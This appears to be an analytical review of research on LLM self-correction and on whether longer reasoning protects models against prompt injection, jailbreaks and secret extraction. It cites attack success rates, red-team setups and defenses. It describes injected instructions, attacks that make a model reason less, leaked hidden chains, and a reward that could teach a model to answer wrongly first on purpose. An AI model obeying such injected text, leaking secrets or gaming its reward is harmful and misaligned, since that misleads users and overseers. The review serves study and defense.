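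### Do models trained to revise escape the problem?

Developers can train a model to revise well, but ordinary training tends to teach it not to revise at all. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the reward, which a model can earn in full either by learning to fix its first answer or by learning to give the best first answer it can and then repeat it. The reward doesn't favor fixing over repeating, and repeating is easier to learn. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) reports the same problem in a model that writes code to reproduce charts. After one form of training, the model repeated its first solution in 46.9% of cases and improved only 3.4% of the charts.

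Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first trains the second answer while holding the first answer close to what the original model would write, so that the two don't merge. The second stage trains both and adds a bonus to the reward for the second answer:

$$b=\alpha\,(R_2-R_1)$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\alpha=2$, the second answer scores 3 if it corrects a mistake, 1 if it keeps a right answer, 0 if it stays wrong and −2 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

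On 500 MATH problems, the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash were:

| Method | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Self-refine | 52.8% | 51.8% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Training made revision worthwhile mostly by teaching the model to leave correct answers unchanged. The model also fixed a larger share of its mistakes after training, but it still failed to fix about six out of seven.

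The bonus could teach a model to get its first answer wrong, because a wrong answer followed by a right one scores 3 points in total, while two right answers score only 2. This doesn't seem to have happened on MATH, where the first answers also improved.

Reasoning models check their work inside the chain of thought, without a second prompt. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight of these models on five mathematics tests. They marked every point where a chain stated a possible answer and counted all text after the first one as reflection. More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

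These models largely avoid the damage seen in the older experiments, but they also repair few finished answers. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found even less benefit. When DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after answering, it corrected only five failed answers, and all five corrections were to formatting.

These counts leave out mistakes that a model catches before it first states an answer. Reasoning models can recover from errors inserted into their chains, which suggests they can be good at catching such mistakes. Training on examples of reflection also seems to improve a model's first answers. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on chains with either one or six stated answers, using the same number of tokens. The six-answer chains raised final accuracy by 4.05 points, of which 3.75 came from better first answers and only 0.3 from better reflection.

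Training a model to judge solutions is a more direct approach. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that learned to find faults in mathematical proofs and to correct its own proofs before submitting them. A further check tests whether the faults it reports are real, which addresses the false rejections that made GPT-4's self-critique fail. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) uses a similar loop when the model runs. The model writes a pool of solutions, grades each one several times, averages the grades, and revises the best solutions using their harshest reviews. Averaging, like voting, can't remove an error that every review shares.

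Good reasoning doesn't guarantee a stable answer either. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) repeatedly challenged Qwen3 models' answers and found cases where the chain of thought still reached the right conclusion but the final answer switched to a wrong one. GPT-OSS 20B and a Gemma 4 model rarely changed their answers on the same questions.

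## Does longer reasoning protect against deliberate manipulation?

Typos and stray remarks disturb a model by accident, but an attacker chooses the input that makes it fail and can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q=1\%$, this is 87% after 200 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, though. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. The model was operating a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking on. At 17.8% per attempt, the formula predicts near certainty after 200 attempts, so some of the tasks must have been much harder to attack than others.

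In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in something the model reads for its user, such as an email or a web page. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get an answer that the developer's rules forbid. Longer reasoning could help against both by letting the model check where an instruction came from and whether a rule applies to the request.

### Attacks on OpenAI's o1 models

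Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In their simplest tests, the prompt contained a mathematics problem, a block of text and an instruction to ignore the block. An attacker wrote the block to try to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. Each goal was a specific number, so it was clear whether an attack had worked. The researchers did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what kind to expect.

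For a given amount of attacker effort, the success rate of attacks generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The result was similar for instructions planted in web pages. In one chain of thought, the model considered answering 42, noted that the text urging this was inside the block it should ignore, and decided against it. More attacker effort raised the success rate again, so longer reasoning makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

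A little reasoning sometimes made an attack more likely to succeed. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the right answer, the model had to solve the problem and then multiply the result by seven, and it couldn't do both with almost no reasoning.

The usual defense is adversarial training, which trains a model on examples of attacks, so developers have to anticipate what attackers will do. Zaremba and colleagues think longer reasoning avoids this because it helps a model apply a rule to a case unlike any in its training. They compare the model to a judge who gets more time to apply the law. But the model also needs a rule to apply, knowledge of that rule, and the ability to tell instructions from data, none of which more reasoning time supplies.

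Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful attacks at each level, and the researchers then tried each attack on the other four levels:

| | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

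The trend favors longer reasoning, but 20 attacks per level is a small sample. The attacks in the second row also differ between levels. Level 1 was tested on attacks that had beaten levels 2 to 5, while level 5 was tested on attacks that had beaten levels 1 to 4. If beating longer reasoning takes a stronger attack, level 1 had the harder test.

### Where longer reasoning didn't help

Longer reasoning gave little protection when another language model reworded requests for harmful information. The reworded requests often had no obvious harmful purpose, and answering them did not clearly break OpenAI's rules. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to vague rules and a mismatch between the rules and the grading, since extra thought can't settle a question that the rules leave open. That seems right for the examples they show, but many real safety rules are similarly vague, so the results on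 arithmetic may be a poor guide to them. Longer reasoning did help against a collection of 35 known jailbreak methods.

An attacker can also try to make the model reason less. This attack worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Developers can at least watch for it, because an unusually short chain of reasoning is easy to detect.

The last exception is that, at every reasoning level above the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of chains than in chains of median length. In some of these long chains, the model had got stuck in an unproductive loop. As with ordinary mistakes, the length may be a symptom of confusion rather than its cause. Raising the reasoning level still made the models safer on average.

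### Forcing open models to reason for longer

OpenAI's paper gives few details about how it controlled the amount of reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, used a simple public method on twelve models with downloadable weights. The method cuts off the reasoning at a set number of tokens and makes the model answer. If the reasoning would end sooner, the method adds "Wait" and the model continues.

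When the reasoning limit was raised from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ 32B went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to ignoring about 75%. In another test, attackers tried to extract a secret from the model's instructions, and the share of attempts in which QwQ kept the secret rose from around 60% to 80%. The limit made little difference to refusals of harmful requests, and Qwen3 8B refused about 70% of them throughout.

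Wu and colleagues point out that their prompts explicitly told the models not to follow instructions in the data, and longer reasoning gave the models more opportunity to apply this rule. Some of the improvement may also come from an artificially low starting point, because a limit of 100 tokens stops a reasoning model partway through its reasoning, which its training has not prepared it for.

### When the attacker can see the reasoning

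The results reverse if the chain itself has to be safe. Wu and colleagues rescored the chains, counting a failure whenever malicious or secret text appeared anywhere in the reasoning, regardless of the final answer. By this measure, R1-Qwen 14B's robustness to injected instructions fell from about 90% with 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000. Its protection of secrets fell by roughly 60%, and robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% across the models.

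The same output can pass if only the final answer is scored but fail if the chain of thought is scored too. For example, a model might write out a password while reasoning that it must not reveal it, then leave it out of the answer. The scores differ because of what was scored, not because the models behaved differently when someone was watching.

Wu and colleagues explain the decline with a formula like the one for repeated attacks. If every token has at least a probability $p$ of being harmful, whatever came before it, the chance of harmful text somewhere in $L$ tokens is at least

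$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

If each token independently has a $p=0.01\%$ chance of being harmful, the chance that a chain contains harmful text is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. By definition, extending a chain can't reduce the amount of harmful text it contains. But whether the chance approaches 100% depends on the risk staying above some minimum. If the risk were 1% in the first thousand tokens and halved with every further thousand, the total would never exceed 2%. A model that has recognized an attack might behave like this, although the steep declines in the experiments suggest that these models mostly didn't.

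Longer reasoning therefore gives a model more computation for checking instructions, but also produces more text in which something can go wrong. To see how the two effects combine, suppose that a model starts with a 40% chance of obeying an injected instruction in its final answer, that every 1,000 tokens of reasoning halve this chance, and that each token has a 0.01% chance of being harmful. These numbers are invented:

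| Length of chain | Obeys in final answer | Harmful text in chain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 37% | 1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 20% | 10% |
| 4,000 tokens | 2.5% | 33% |
| 16,000 tokens | under 0.001% | 80% |

The attacker's goal determines which column matters. Wu and colleagues consider exposed reasoning a smaller worry for prompt injection, because an attacker who wants a false summary needs the final answer to be wrong. But if the attacker wants a password or dangerous instructions, these only need to appear once, anywhere the attacker can read them.

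Hiding the chain from users removes much of this risk, but not all. Some models use tools while they reason, and a harmful action can cause damage before the model gives a final answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting models write tool calls in their chains. Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls 100% of the time with a limit of 100 tokens and about 87% of the time with a limit of 8,000. The models had no real tools, so the test is only a first indication. Hidden chains can also leak. In a public competition, attackers got each of the two o1 models to reveal its reasoning at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

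### Judging references before using them

A model can also reason about an attack without reasoning for long. In *Chain-of-Defensive-Thought*, Wang, Hosseini and Feizi (2025) had models judge their references before answering from them. They numbered the references in the prompt and asked the model which were relevant and which were reliable. Worked examples showed the model how to list these in a sentence or two and then answer using only the reliable ones.

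They tested 18 models from 2023 and 2024 on 100 questions from each of two sets, with ten passages from a web search for every question. They then corrupted one passage, either with an injected instruction or with false information that supported a wrong answer. These are results for the first set, Natural Questions. Accuracy is under whichever attack lowered it more, and attack success is the higher of the two rates at which the attacker's chosen answer appeared:

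| Model | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, defensive prompt | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, defensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 50% | 91% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5% | 56% | 93% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 51% | 75% | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 59% | 45% | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 63% | 65% | 22% | 34% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 47% | 28% | 61% |

Without any corruption, GPT-4o scored 60% with the ordinary prompt and 63% with the defensive one. Averaged over all 18 models, the defensive prompt raised accuracy under attack by 27.5 points on Natural Questions and 19.9 points on RealTime QA. Accuracy on clean references also rose, by 1.3 points.

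The defense did not help every model. Attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded more often with the defense on both sets of questions. (The paper gives Haiku's highest attack success on Natural Questions as 23%, but it also reports 34% for injected instructions.) Llama 2 became both more accurate and easier to attack. This is possible because grading depends only on whether an answer contains certain phrases, so an answer with both the right phrase and the attacker's phrase counts as both correct and a successful attack.

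A very short chain made a large difference for most of these models, much as an instruction to restore damaged text helped more than switching on long reasoning. But the defensive prompt also includes new instructions and an example with an unreliable passage, so the reasoning may not account for all of the improvement. The test also left nine of the ten passages intact. Wang and colleagues want the model to cross-check its sources, which works when most of them are reliable. If an attacker planted several passages that agreed, cross-checking could favor the false answer, just as a vote does when most of the votes share an error.

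### What developers report about newer models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, compares two other Claude models with thinking on and off. The security company Gray Swan ran automated attackers that had practiced on the test scenarios, with 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded without additional protection against injections:

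| Test | Opus 5, thinking on | Opus 5, thinking off | Sonnet 5, thinking on | Sonnet 5, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 2.68% | 3.61% | 0.30% | 0.15% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 84.94% | 19.47% | 40.30% |
| Computer use | 0.18% | 3.57% | 2.25% | 4.86% |

In computer use, fewer attacks succeeded with thinking on, but the coding results are mixed. Opus 5's coding figures are hard to interpret because a safety filter passed many requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which answered 57% of requests in the test with the older attacker. None of Sonnet 5's requests in that test went to another model. The stronger attacker succeeded about half as often against Sonnet 5 with thinking on. The older attacker succeeded more often with thinking on, but that result is based on only about 24 successes with thinking and 12 without, in 8,000 attempts.

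The computer-use results are also less certain than the number of attempts suggests. About 100 attacks on Opus 5 succeeded with thinking off and 5 with it on, but the first group came from four scenarios and the second from one. A different set of 14 scenarios could have produced different results.

Similar comparisons in some earlier system cards are unreliable. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan found that runs of Claude 5 models labeled "without thinking" had used thinking because the default setting had changed. For an older model, Opus 4.8, VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports a browser test with safeguards on, in which attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts with thinking and in none without it. The same article says OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks through connectors, which link the model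 to outside services.

Differences between models can be much larger than the effect of thinking. In a separate Gray Swan benchmark, every model used extended thinking. An attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 1.0% against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash (the most robust model from another developer), and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. The comparison is not quite even because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's general safety filters and the other models may have had different protections.

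Separate safeguards can also protect a model more than thinking does. Anthropic's probes scan what an agent's tools return and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Against the stronger coding attacker, with thinking on, the probes cut the attack success rate from 91% to 18% for Opus 5, though only from 19% to 16% for Sonnet 5. In a browser test with 110 scenarios, 2.64% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded without safeguards, and none succeeded when Anthropic added the probes and a second filter that blocks dangerous actions.
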